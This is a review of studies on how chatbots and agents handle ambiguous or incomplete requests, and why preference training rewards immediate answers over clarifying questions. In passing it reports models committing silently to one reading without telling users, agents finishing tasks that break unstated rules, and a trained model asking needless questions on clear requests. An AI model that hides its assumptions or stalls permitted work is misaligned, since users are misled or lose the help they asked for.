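The return also depends on how the investor paid in. Over five years, a single payment into the Direct plan earned 15.67% a year, while monthly payments earned 13.66%. Some of the test questions came from an investor who had "been investing" since 2021, which could mean either. In 81 answers, models gave a return without mentioning the two ways of paying in, and all 81 assumed a single payment. For an investor who pays monthly, 15.67% is about two percentage points too high.

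Yadav and colleagues call this frame collapse, meaning that a model commits to one reading of an underspecified question without establishing it or telling the user. Fact-checking misses this error too, because the figure matches its source. In a related experiment, they gave GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, the data and asked it to judge 96 wrong answers, and it accepted 53.

The models could find the right figure when the question stated the plan and the payment pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were correct every time, and most of the 11 models tested were correct in 75% to 99% of cases.

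Fuller questions hardly helped when the data were poorly labelled. Yadav and colleagues asked three older models about figures in such records. One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money people invest minus the money they withdraw. The record contained only a field named "growth", which held the change in the funds' total assets. GPT-4.1 reported this number as the inflow, although it was 2.9 times too high. Rewriting the questions to name the required quantity reduced wrong answers only from 96 to 94 out of 162. Giving the models all the candidate figures with clear labels helped much more, reducing wrong answers from 96 out of 126 to 7 on the 14 questions where the poorly labelled record held the wrong quantity.

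These experiments show how such errors arise but not how common they are, because Yadav and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and did not measure how often real investors leave these details out.

### When the chatbot guesses

In each of these experiments, the researchers had an independent way to decide what the question should mean, such as a stored answer, a picture or a detail they had fixed themselves. A chatbot that rewrites a user's request has to guess what the user meant. Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this kind of rewriting with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models*. The final data came from 211 people, who read existing conversations and continued each with a request of their own.

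The model assigned each request to one of 24 categories, such as factual query, tutorial request or personal advice, and the participant said whether the category was right. GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time and GPT-4 90%. The system then added a summary of the conversation and a standard instruction for that category to the request. Participants saw one answer to the expanded request and one to their original wording, without knowing which was which.

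Users chose the answer to their own wording in 56.6% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 and 53.5% with GPT-4, though the GPT-4 result was not statistically significant. Bodonhelyi and colleagues counted only requests that the model had categorized correctly, so wrong categories can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the category contained none of the missing details. "Recommend a dinner menu" might count as planning, for which the instruction asks for a structured plan with key steps, but the chatbot still wouldn't know about the twelve guests or the nut allergy.

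A standard instruction can also add things the user doesn't want. For factual queries, the instruction was to give a comprehensive response with references, which doesn't suit someone who only wants a date. The participants were continuing other people's conversations, so they had little at stake, and people with a real problem might have chosen differently.

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, got the opposite result with real ChatGPT conversations. They found messages in which a user seemed dissatisfied, then had GPT-4o rewrite the user's previous request using the earlier conversation. GPT-4o answered the rewritten request and judged the new answer better than the original in about 80% of cases.

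Rewriting probably accounts for only part of that success. The original replies had already disappointed someone, so a second reply to the same wording would often have looked better too, but the study did not test this. The model answering the rewrites also made a large difference. Rewrites by Meta's small Llama 3 8B won 36% of comparisons when Llama answered them, but 59% when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was also judging its own answers, and in a sample of 100 comparisons it never chose a tie, while the human judges were undecided in 23%.

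The success rate rose from 78% in conversations with fewer than five turns to 83% in longer ones. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, it rose from 68% to 81%. In a longer conversation, the user may have already given details that the rewriter would otherwise have to guess.

When the conversation left out a detail, GPT-4o listed the assumptions it had made. In one rewrite that led to a worse answer, it assumed the user had Excel 2016. Human readers found the assumptions very plausible in 65% of the cases that involved any, but Sarkar and colleagues found no clear link between plausibility and success. Their conclusion says there was one, which contradicts their own results. They recommend that a chatbot ask a question early in a conversation instead of guessing.

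A true detail from the user and a guess by the chatbot can look identical in a rewritten request, but only the true detail gives the model new information about the user. If the vegan host adds "vegan, for twelve", the chatbot is much more likely to suggest the right menu. If the chatbot adds "for a family of four" because most people who ask want that, it has only written down the assumption it would have made anyway.

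A prompt can contain too many details, even if they are all accurate. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements in 240 artificial prompts and found that models inferred missing requirements inconsistently, but also struggled when a prompt spelled out all of them. If a user lists every preference, the model may overlook some.

A chatbot might detect its own guesses by answering a request several times and checking whether the answers agree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with programming tasks. On average, models' answers were 2.8 times as inconsistent for underspecified versions of the tasks as for the originals, so disagreement is a useful warning. But on one set of short tasks, between 50% and 73% of the underspecified versions produced ten programs that all behaved the same way, because the model had made the same guess each time. Comparing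 those answers would not have revealed the guess.

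## Models that notice ambiguity and answer anyway

A chatbot that guesses silently may have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tried to tell these cases apart by having models answer a set of questions and, in a separate test, judge whether the same questions were ambiguous.

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a set of real Google searches. AmbigQA's annotators had found several readings for 575 of them and only one for the other 425. They had also rewritten each ambiguous question once for every reading, about 4.3 times on average. Su and Cardie tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. GPT-5 nano then labelled each reply according to whether it contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

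Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous. But when asked to respond to the same questions, seven of the ten answered more than 95% of them, and the lowest rate was 86%. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, on only 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, and the six OpenAI models each did so on less than 1%.

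Su and Cardie repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, much as a chatbot with web search would have. With the passages, the models answered more accurately but asked even fewer clarifying questions. Haiku's rate of asking fell to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that a passage makes a question look answerable. For example, a passage about the 1982 film of *Annie* gives the model an actress to name, whether or not the user meant that film.

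### How much the models recognised

A model that called every question ambiguous would flag all 575 ambiguous ones without recognising anything. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the ambiguous questions that a model correctly flags and the clear ones that it correctly leaves alone. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does flagging everything. Su and Cardie don't report this measure, but their results without passages are enough to calculate it:

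| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Balanced accuracy | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 53.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 50.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

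GPT-4o flagged more ambiguous questions than any other model, but it also flagged most of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell the two groups apart. The average for all ten models was 56%, so it is too strong to say that most of them "know" when a question is ambiguous. GPT-4o also called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although the annotators had written each one to have a single reading.

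Some of the questions behind these false alarms may actually be ambiguous, since AmbigQA counts a question as clear if its annotators found only one reading. But the models' reasons for flagging a question also often differed from people's. Even when models correctly flagged a question, they attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope much less often.

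With passages, the models got slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, while asking for clarification even less often. Balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, to an average of 60%. Su and Cardie understate this improvement when they report that the passages mainly made models more willing to call a question clear.

Models therefore still recognise ambiguity more often than they act on it, but the gap is smaller than the flag rates suggest. GPT-4.1 flagged ambiguous questions 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, while the rate at which it asked for clarification differed by only 0.3 points. It could weakly distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones but almost never acted on the difference. Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so the few clarifying questions they asked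 were not a response to ambiguity.

Acting on such a weak signal would annoy users. Suppose 23% of requests need a clarifying question, roughly the share that Herlihy and colleagues gave their worst grade. If GPT-4.1 asked a question whenever it flagged a request, it would do so for 573 of every 1,000 requests, and 399 of those questions would be unnecessary. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports this problem in models that were prompted to ask through instructions alone: they either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

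### What the experiment leaves out

Su and Cardie told the models to answer the questions directly, which discouraged them from asking for clarification. That instruction probably doesn't fully explain why the models answered ambiguous questions. In an appendix, GPT-4o got 53.6% of the ambiguous questions right under a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", compared with 53.4% in the main test. Its accuracy would have fallen sharply if it had refused the 80% it could identify as ambiguous, so it presumably kept answering them.

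Su and Cardie's labeling scheme also counts a reply that states an assumption as a plain answer. For example, the AmbigQA question *Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?* doesn't name the sport. A model could reply "Assuming you mean the NBA" and then name the winner, which tells the user about the ambiguity without asking anything. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, avoids this problem by using separate categories for agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and agents that show no sign of noticing.

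GPT-5 nano's labels are also inconsistent with each other. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question, and none as refusals. If those labels were right, at least 99.2% of the replies would have contained only an answer, but the reported figure is 91.7%. Errors this large make it unwise to compare models whose rates differ by one or two points, but they don't undermine the finding that the models rarely asked clarifying questions.

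These are also not the latest models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The two Claude models are listed as version 3.5 in the text but as version 4.5, which came out in autumn 2025, in the appendix.

### Signals inside the model

A model may detect ambiguity that it doesn't report. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for signs of ambiguity in the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives only these numbers, to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. In three small models from Meta, Mistral and Google, the probe correctly classified 91% to 95% of AmbigQA questions. A probe that used one to three of the thousands of neurons in a layer did nearly as well.

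Compared with a balanced accuracy of 56%, these figures suggest that models encode far more about ambiguity than their output shows. But Su and Cardie's clear questions were searches that had been clear from the start, whereas Zhang and colleagues used rewrites of the ambiguous questions. Their rewrite of the All-Star question, for example, names the NBA. Rewrites usually contain an extra name, place or date, so a probe could do well by detecting that detail, without detecting whether the model represented two readings.

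The signal also appeared very early. Models process text in a series of layers, and in all three models the probe's accuracy levelled off before the fifth layer. That seems early for a model to detect that a question has several answers, but not for it to detect a date. Zhang and colleagues also ran their probes on 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and correctly classified 89% to 98% of them as clear. But quiz questions tend to be full of detail, so this check cannot rule out that the probes were detecting detail rather than clarity. AmbigQA's naturally clear questions would have been a better test.

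Zhang and colleagues then took ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly and pushed its activations towards the pattern that appeared when it asked for clarification or refused. When they pushed all the neurons, the models held back on 54% to 69% of AmbigQA questions. When they pushed only the one to three most informative neurons, the models held back on 13% to 52%. The models were therefore capable of holding back. But they had derived the pattern by comparing ambiguous questions that a model declined to answer with clear questions that it answered, so the pattern may represent reluctance to answer as much as ambiguity.

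Missing details may affect a model's activations less than double meanings do. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) tested four models with invented words, some with two separate meanings and others with one general meaning. Adding a word that settled which of two meanings applied changed the activations, especially in the middle layers, but adding a more specific word to a general one hardly changed them. The general and specific words may have been too similar for a difference to show, or the model may keep the general meaning when the detail makes no difference to what comes next. A request like "Recommend a dinner menu" is more like the general words because it leaves out details.

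### Requests with an obvious gap

Newer models ask much more often when something essential is plainly missing. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they consider important for keeping people in control of their own decisions, including asking clarifying questions. For the clarifying-question test, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 requests from imaginary users who each leave out a crucial fact. One user is spending three days in "a new city" on $100 a day and asks where to find authentic local food, without naming the city.

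OpenAI's o3 model scored each reply by starting at ten points and making deductions:

| Problem with the reply | Points lost |
|---|---|
| It asks no clarifying question | 10 |
| Its questions miss the most important unknown | 4 |
| Its questions are confusing or hard to understand | 3 |
| It doesn't explain why the information is needed | 2 |

A reply without a question scores zero, and a reply with one always keeps at least one point. A model that asks in half its replies can therefore score at most 50%, so the average score is only the minimum share of replies in which the model could have asked a question.

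The 25 models averaged 24.2%. Twelve scored under 10%, including GPT-4o with 0.4% and Claude 3 Opus with 0.6%. The top scores were 81.4% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 78.3% for xAI's Grok-4 and 77.9% for GPT-5 without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 62.2%. These models all came out in July or August 2025, so for requests like these, asking went from rare to normal among leading models in less than a year.

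OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 in the same week of April 2025. Although o3 is the stronger reasoner, it scored 4.3% while GPT-4.1 scored 35.3%, so general ability doesn't explain the change. The difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the two models to respond.

Su and Cardie's experiment also tested GPT-4.1, which asked for clarification on about 0.3% of ambiguous questions. In HumanAgencyBench, it must have asked in at least 35% of its replies. HumanAgencyBench didn't tell models to answer directly, and GPT-4.1 had written the requests after being told to make the missing fact "extremely obvious". A model can't sensibly recommend a restaurant without knowing the city, but it can answer most AmbigQA questions without noticing that another answer exists. The high HumanAgencyBench scores therefore show that recent models ask when they can't sensibly proceed, but not that they ask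 when they could make a plausible guess.

HumanAgencyBench also contains no complete requests, so a model that asked a good question every time would get a perfect score. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions, and they advise against trying to maximise the scores. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a more demanding test for agents that penalises unnecessary questions as well as missed ones.

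### A habit that depends on the instructions

One older model, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was an exception. It scored 66.9%, while the version from four months earlier scored 1.1%. But the October version's score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the request, such as a word limit or an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

Sturgeon and colleagues did not determine the cause. Perhaps the model had learned to ask mainly in response to bare messages like those in the test, so any added text made it less likely to ask. In that case the 66.9% would be a poor guide to what users experienced, because chatbot companies normally put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message.

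The researchers tested nine models from 2026 with different system prompts to see whether they were as sensitive as the older Claude. Adding a sentence about being a helpful assistant changed each model's overall score by at most 3.9 points. This suggests the older Claude was unusual, but the overall score averages six behaviours and could hide a larger change in one of them.

More pointed instructions did affect how much the models asked. One prompt told them to support the user's autonomy, and another told them to respond directly and avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. The score for clarifying questions averaged 12.9 points higher with the autonomy prompt than with the other, and the difference ranged from 5.0 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sturgeon and colleagues report only these differences, not the scores themselves, so their results don't show whether the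 2026 models ask more than GPT-5 did.

Some companies tell their chatbots to try answering before they ask for details. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes Claude Opus 4.7's instructions in the company's apps from April 2026. According to these instructions, when a request leaves out minor details, "the person typically wants Claude to make a reasonable attempt now". Claude should ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information, for instance when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as web search or the user's calendar could supply the missing detail, Claude should try that before asking. It should also try to ask no more than one question per reply.

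If Claude rarely asks clarifying questions in its app, that could therefore be partly intentional. Anthropic does not apply these instructions when developers use the model through its API, so Claude may ask more questions in tests run that way than it does in the app. The policy also relies on the model to judge which details are minor. The dinner request, for example, leaves out both the number of courses, which is usually a minor detail, and a guest's nut allergy, which is not.

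### Agents that act on their guesses

A wrong guess can do more damage when a model is working as an agent, changing files or running programs instead of writing a reply. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which gives models ambiguous programming requirements, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still asked fewer questions than the annotators considered necessary. Claude asked slightly fewer when it used extended reasoning. According to the study, this is because extra reasoning mainly helps a model develop the interpretation it has already chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions, but many of them missed the important ambiguities.

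In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2026: two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, two from DeepSeek and one from Zhipu. They prepared 48 computer tasks with complete instructions, then made other versions of each in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, one version of a request to count the lines in a file asked for a suitable summary instead, and another named the file without saying what to do with it. Every model ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work.

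In three of the four harnesses (the software around the model), agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. Rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a rate for "GPT-5.6" or "DeepSeek" means little without the name of the harness.

With complete instructions, the agents finished the task without breaking any of its rules in 76.5% of runs. When the goal was missing, this success rate fell to 12.5%. Part of this drop is an artefact of the test, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run in which the agent sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each such run with the same agent's average under complete instructions, which raised the estimated success rate with a missing goal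 to 36.6%.

When constraints were missing, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but none of the finished runs obeyed all the rules. The test is harsh because it judged agents by rules they had never received, but they could have asked about them and seldom did. Replacing the runs in which they asked would have raised success only from zero to 3.2%. These estimates imply that the agents asked in roughly a third of runs with a missing goal and in about 4% of those with missing constraints.

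The difference makes sense if models mostly notice gaps that stop them from working. An agent that knows only which file to use can tell that its task is missing, but an agent with a clear goal can start work without any sign that some of the data is off limits.

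## Why training favours an immediate answer

Models that reason better don't always ask more clarifying questions, which suggests that the habit of answering immediately comes largely from training. Researchers mostly suspect preference training. Usually, a model writes two or more replies to a request, a rater picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. The rater sees the conversation so far and the competing replies, but not what the user would have written next. A clarifying question does badly in this comparison because it helps the user only in the model's next reply.

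Herlihy and colleagues developed this explanation in 2024. They call it a conjecture and support it with chat logs, a formal argument and simulated requests for recommendations. They did not test it directly by training one model on single replies and another on whole conversations.

### How GPT-4 answered incomplete requests

Herlihy and colleagues took their 600 chat requests from a public collection called OpenAssistant. GPT-4 graded them for missing information and gave more than 23% the worst grade (the paper's conclusion says "over 25%"). In one of these requests, the user wanted places to park near 72nd Street. In another, the user wrote only that a friend barely talked to them any more and that they didn't know why.

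GPT-4 was not a reliable grader, so the 23% figure for the chat logs could be wrong in either direction. Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,200 artificial requests for films, gifts and house plants, in which they controlled how many details appeared. It caught only 14% of the requests that revealed at most one detail, and just one of the 99 about films. If it missed similar requests in the chat logs, the true rate could be far above 23%. But the test used a mechanical rule that could count a request for a horror film as critically incomplete because it gave no release date, audience or running time. Plenty of people would be happy with a list of good horror films, so GPT-4 may have been right to disagree. The researchers list human validation as a next step.

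They also had GPT-4 reply to the requests without special instructions, then sort the replies by type. Direct answers were by far the most common type at every grade. GPT-4 hedged and asked questions more often when the request left out more information, but never enough to change the ranking of reply types. It was more reliable at sorting replies, agreeing with human labels on 81% of 280 replies. It recognised 94% of the replies that asked a few questions, but only 65% of the hedged ones. The lead of direct answers may therefore be somewhat smaller than it looked, but the shortage of questions is probably real.

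### What preference training maximises

Herlihy and colleagues compare two goals. In slightly simplified form, preference training looks for the model that maximises

E[U(θ, q, a)], with θ and q drawn from the rating process,

while users would be best served by the model that maximises

E[U(θ, C)], with θ and q drawn from real users.

θ is the user's intent, q is the request, a is a single reply, and C is the whole conversation that starts with q. U measures how useful the result is for that intent, and E is the average over many cases. The two goals differ in whose intents and how much of the conversation they count.

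Raters stand in for users, but they usually didn't write the request, so they have to guess what its author wanted. Their guesses may not match the real spread of intents. They may also value different things than users do. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier research which found that raters preferred longer, more detailed replies than users did. A long reply covers more of the possible intents, and the rater, unlike a user, doesn't have to search it for the useful part. Raters may also give the verdict they think the developer expects. The requests they see may be clearer than real ones, in which case clarifying questions would rarely help.

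The other distortion is that raters judge one reply at a time. A reply that attempts the task, even wrongly or at great length, can look more helpful than a clarifying question. Training on these ratings makes the model less likely to ask questions, although asking may lead to better conversations.

### When a question is worth its cost

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose a request has three possible intents, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer that fits the user's intent is worth 10 and one that doesn't is worth 2. A generic list that partly serves each intent is worth 5. A rater who sees only one turn gives a clarifying question 0, because it contains no answer.

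If the model assumes the most likely intent, it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average. That is higher than the score for the list and much higher than the score for the question, so training pushes the model towards guessing. Over two turns, the question leads to a fitting answer, which is worth 10 minus a deduction for the user's time and patience. Asking then scores higher than guessing if the deduction is under 4.

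| Situation | Value of guessing | Value of a generic list | Asking wins if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest intent 0.5, misfit worth 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Likeliest intent 0.5, misfit worth −2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Likeliest intent 0.95, misfit worth 2 | 9.6 | 5 | 0.4 |

When a misfit does harm and is worth −2, guessing falls to 4 and the generic list becomes the best single reply. When one intent has a probability of 0.95, guessing is worth 9.6 and a question rarely pays. In general, asking beats guessing when

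cost of the question < (1 − p) × (value of a fit − value of a misfit),

where p is the probability of the likeliest intent. A rare intent can still justify a question if the harm is great enough. If there is a 1% chance that a guest has a nut allergy and a misfit is worth −500, guessing is worth only 4.9, and any question that costs less than 5.1 is better.

Raters who misjudge users can skew the result further. If they think the most likely intent has a probability of 0.9 when it is really 0.5, guessing scores 9.2 in training but only 6 in use. If they like long replies and give the list a 7, it beats a guess worth 6, and training produces a generic answer. The same process could therefore produce users' two most common complaints, that a reply missed their intent and that it was too general.

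This calculation slightly undervalues guessing because it allows a second turn only after a question, although users can also correct a wrong guess. If reading and correcting a wrong answer subtracts 6, and the next answer always fits, guessing is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7, so asking is better only if the question subtracts less than 3. Users have to answer every question but correct only the wrong guesses. Someone who gets the wrong dinner menu can type "vegan, for twelve" and lose half a minute, so an immediate answer is often sensible. But if an agent deletes the wrong files, the user may not be able to undo the mistake.

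### Film recommendations for simulated users

Herlihy and colleagues tested the two-turn argument with requests for films. Each simulated user had up to four requirements, covering genre, release date, audience and running time, and the request included only some of them. GPT-4 either replied as usual or was instructed to ask up to three questions or to hedge. If it recommended films, the conversation ended. If it asked questions, another language model answered them and GPT-4 replied again. The score was the share of the four requirements that each film met, averaged over all the films recommended.

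Asking scored nothing in the first turn but led to much better recommendations in the second, especially when the request had revealed almost nothing about what the user wanted. Hedging scored worse than answering directly, because its score was an average that included films for users with other tastes. A real user would skip those films, so this scoring undervalues hedged replies. It also undervalues direct answers, since the simulated user couldn't reply "something shorter, please". The experiment shows that GPT-4 recommended better films when it knew more about what the user wanted, but not that asking first beats answering and then adjusting.

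Questions were also the shortest replies. For the least complete requests, direct answers were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations or extended the list of films. Many of these "direct" answers probably resembled the generic list in the calculation. But the researchers counted only the words in the first reply, which leaves out the user's effort in answering the question and reading the second reply.

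Instructions alone changed some of this behaviour. Telling GPT-4 to "ask yourself whether you have sufficient information" made little difference. Telling it more explicitly to ask about important missing factors, and otherwise to answer directly, improved the recommendations for the least complete requests. But GPT-4 then often asked more than three questions, which Herlihy and colleagues consider too many. A third method did slightly better still. It looked up the five most similar past requests and chose the type of reply that had worked best for them.

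The simulated users answered truthfully and never gave up, which Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of real people. But the simulated users also had nothing to say beyond their four requirements, so a good question about which kind of horror film they liked didn't help. Real users could have answered it, so asking might have helped more with them.

### Earlier evidence from preference data

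In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested whether preference training affects grounding, which Clark and Brennan describe as the work of checking that both sides understand each other. They counted three kinds of message: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more, and plain acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and charity appeals, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of every message from the supporter, teacher or persuader.

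GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of the three. Even people rarely asked clarifying questions. Supporters did so in about 3% of messages, compared with none for GPT-3.5, and teachers in nearly 4%, compared with 0.6%.

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and tested it at ten points during each stage. Training it to imitate example replies had no clear effect. During preference training, its use of all three kinds of message matched the human conversations less and less. The correlation between this match and the amount of training was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

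These correlations measure whether the model asked in the same places as people, not how often it asked. Shaikh and colleagues also compare versions of the model before and after preference training. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, while clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, well within the margin of error, and acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. For this model, the study doesn't support the abstract's claim that preference training reduces grounding overall. Results from Llama models that other researchers had trained on human ratings support the claim better. In those models, the three kinds of message became 7.0% or 12.1% rarer on average, depending on the training method.

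Shaikh and colleagues also counted questions in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they had used for Mistral. They found a question in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs slightly but steadily discourages a model from asking questions. However, UltraFeedback is synthetic, so its preferences are not direct evidence of what people choose. The count also included every kind of question, even a polite closing offer of more help.

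Prompting was again a crude fix. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask for clarification when necessary and to use follow-up questions raised its rate of follow-ups in emotional support from 11% to 42%, far above the human rate of 28%. Its few clarifying questions matched the human ones slightly less well than expected by chance.

### Judging a reply by what happens next

If single-turn ratings cause the problem, raters could wait for the next turn before judging a reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed and tested this with simulated raters. They used factual questions with several correct answers and created one simulated user for each answer. When the model asked a clarifying question, each user replied, and the model then answered. The user checked whether the answer was the one they expected. The reply that satisfied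 the most users ranked highest, and a direct answer ranked above a clarifying question if they tied, which discouraged needless questions.

Three small models trained this way scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 on a 100-point measure of how well their answers matched what users expected. Versions trained with an ordinary single-turn rating model scored 4.4 to 5.6 points lower. Both groups asked a question every time, so the gain came from asking better questions, which supports the idea that single-turn ratings are a poor measure of how useful a question is.

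Teaching the models when to ask worked less well. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked 56% of the time. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was somewhat better at choosing to answer directly when its answer would have been right, but it had learned little about which questions were ambiguous.

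Asking also helped on questions that had only one answer, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the original question is unambiguous. The gain may instead have come from hints, because the simulated user had been given the answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. A real person who asks "Who played Annie?" can say which film they mean but can't give hints about the actress, because they don't know who she was.

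Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead by simulating several ways the conversation might continue after each possible reply. A conversation scored well if it completed the task, was short and was rated engaging by another model. Each reply received the average score of its simulated conversations, and the researchers trained a small Llama model to prefer replies with high scores.

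In simulated tests, the trained model reportedly performed tasks 18.5% better, in relative terms, than the best alternative, which was the same model instructed to ask questions. In absolute terms, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that worked rose from 11% to 13%. The improvement on documents was mostly in interactivity, which training had rewarded directly. The interactivity score rose from 62 to 92, while similarity to a target article rose from 35.0 to 36.8 points.

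The test with people is more persuasive. Wu and colleagues had 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, write documents with an anonymous assistant. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time than with conventionally trained models. This is the best evidence so far that training on whole conversations helps users. The test doesn't isolate the effect of questions, because the model also offered suggestions, such as adding an anecdote. It also covered only writing, where users nearly always have preferences they haven't stated. A reward for being engaging may do more harm when someone only wants a date or a unit conversion.

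### Rewarding the right question

AskBench, a test and training method from February 2026, gives the model a reward for each question instead of waiting to see how the conversation ends. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, took exam-style questions, had a model remove essential details and kept a list of what was missing. A medical question, for instance, lost the patient's age, history and test findings. During training, a judge model compared each reply with the list:

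| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

This reverses the incentive created by single-turn raters, who give no credit for asking a clarifying question. Training a small Qwen model this way raised its accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%, slightly above the 56.7% of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model also obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%.

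The model also began to ask questions when nothing was missing. On another set of tasks, it answered every clear request directly before training, but only 62.5% of them afterwards. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a cautious bias that developers can tune. A likely cause is that they built the training dialogues from questions with details removed, so an early answer was always a mistake. The 62.5% is very uncertain, though, because it may represent only five out of eight tasks. All the reported rates for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, which suggests a sample of that size.

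Another reason for caution is that the same training raised the small model's score on complete medical exam questions from 65.3% to 93.6%. A second version, trained to correct false claims, reached 99.2% and beat Gemini. Practice at asking questions shouldn't teach a small model that much medicine. A problem in the training data or the scoring may have inflated these results, and it could also affect the scores for incomplete questions.

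*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, August 2026) takes its training signal from disagreement between models. It gave each request to five different models and grouped their answers by meaning. If the answers fell into several groups, the request was probably missing something. It measured the spread with entropy, which is zero when all five answers agree and about 0.50 when one differs from the other four. The threshold for flagging a request was 0.45, so one differing answer was enough. A separate model also judged whether each request was complete. This judgement conflicted with the entropy result for 52% of the training examples, and another model settled those cases. To choose the best clarifying question, *CLAIM* simulated a user's reply to each of three candidates and picked the one that led to the most agreement among the five models.

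Using several models makes it easier to detect a guess that one model makes every time. On one set of tasks where 88% of requests needed clarification, disagreement among repeated answers from a single model flagged 34%, while disagreement among answers from five models flagged 73%. But if all five models treat a question about unemployment insurance as a question about the United States, their agreement will make the request look complete. On two other sets, disagreement flagged too many requests, 78% where 62% needed clarification and 61% where half did.

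Yang and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 examples so that it could make the decision alone. The results look less uniform beside a model that always asks:

| Test set | Decisions right, trained model | Decisions right if a model always asked |
|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 81.9% | 61.9% |
| IN3 | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| CLAMBER | 65.2% | 50.0% |

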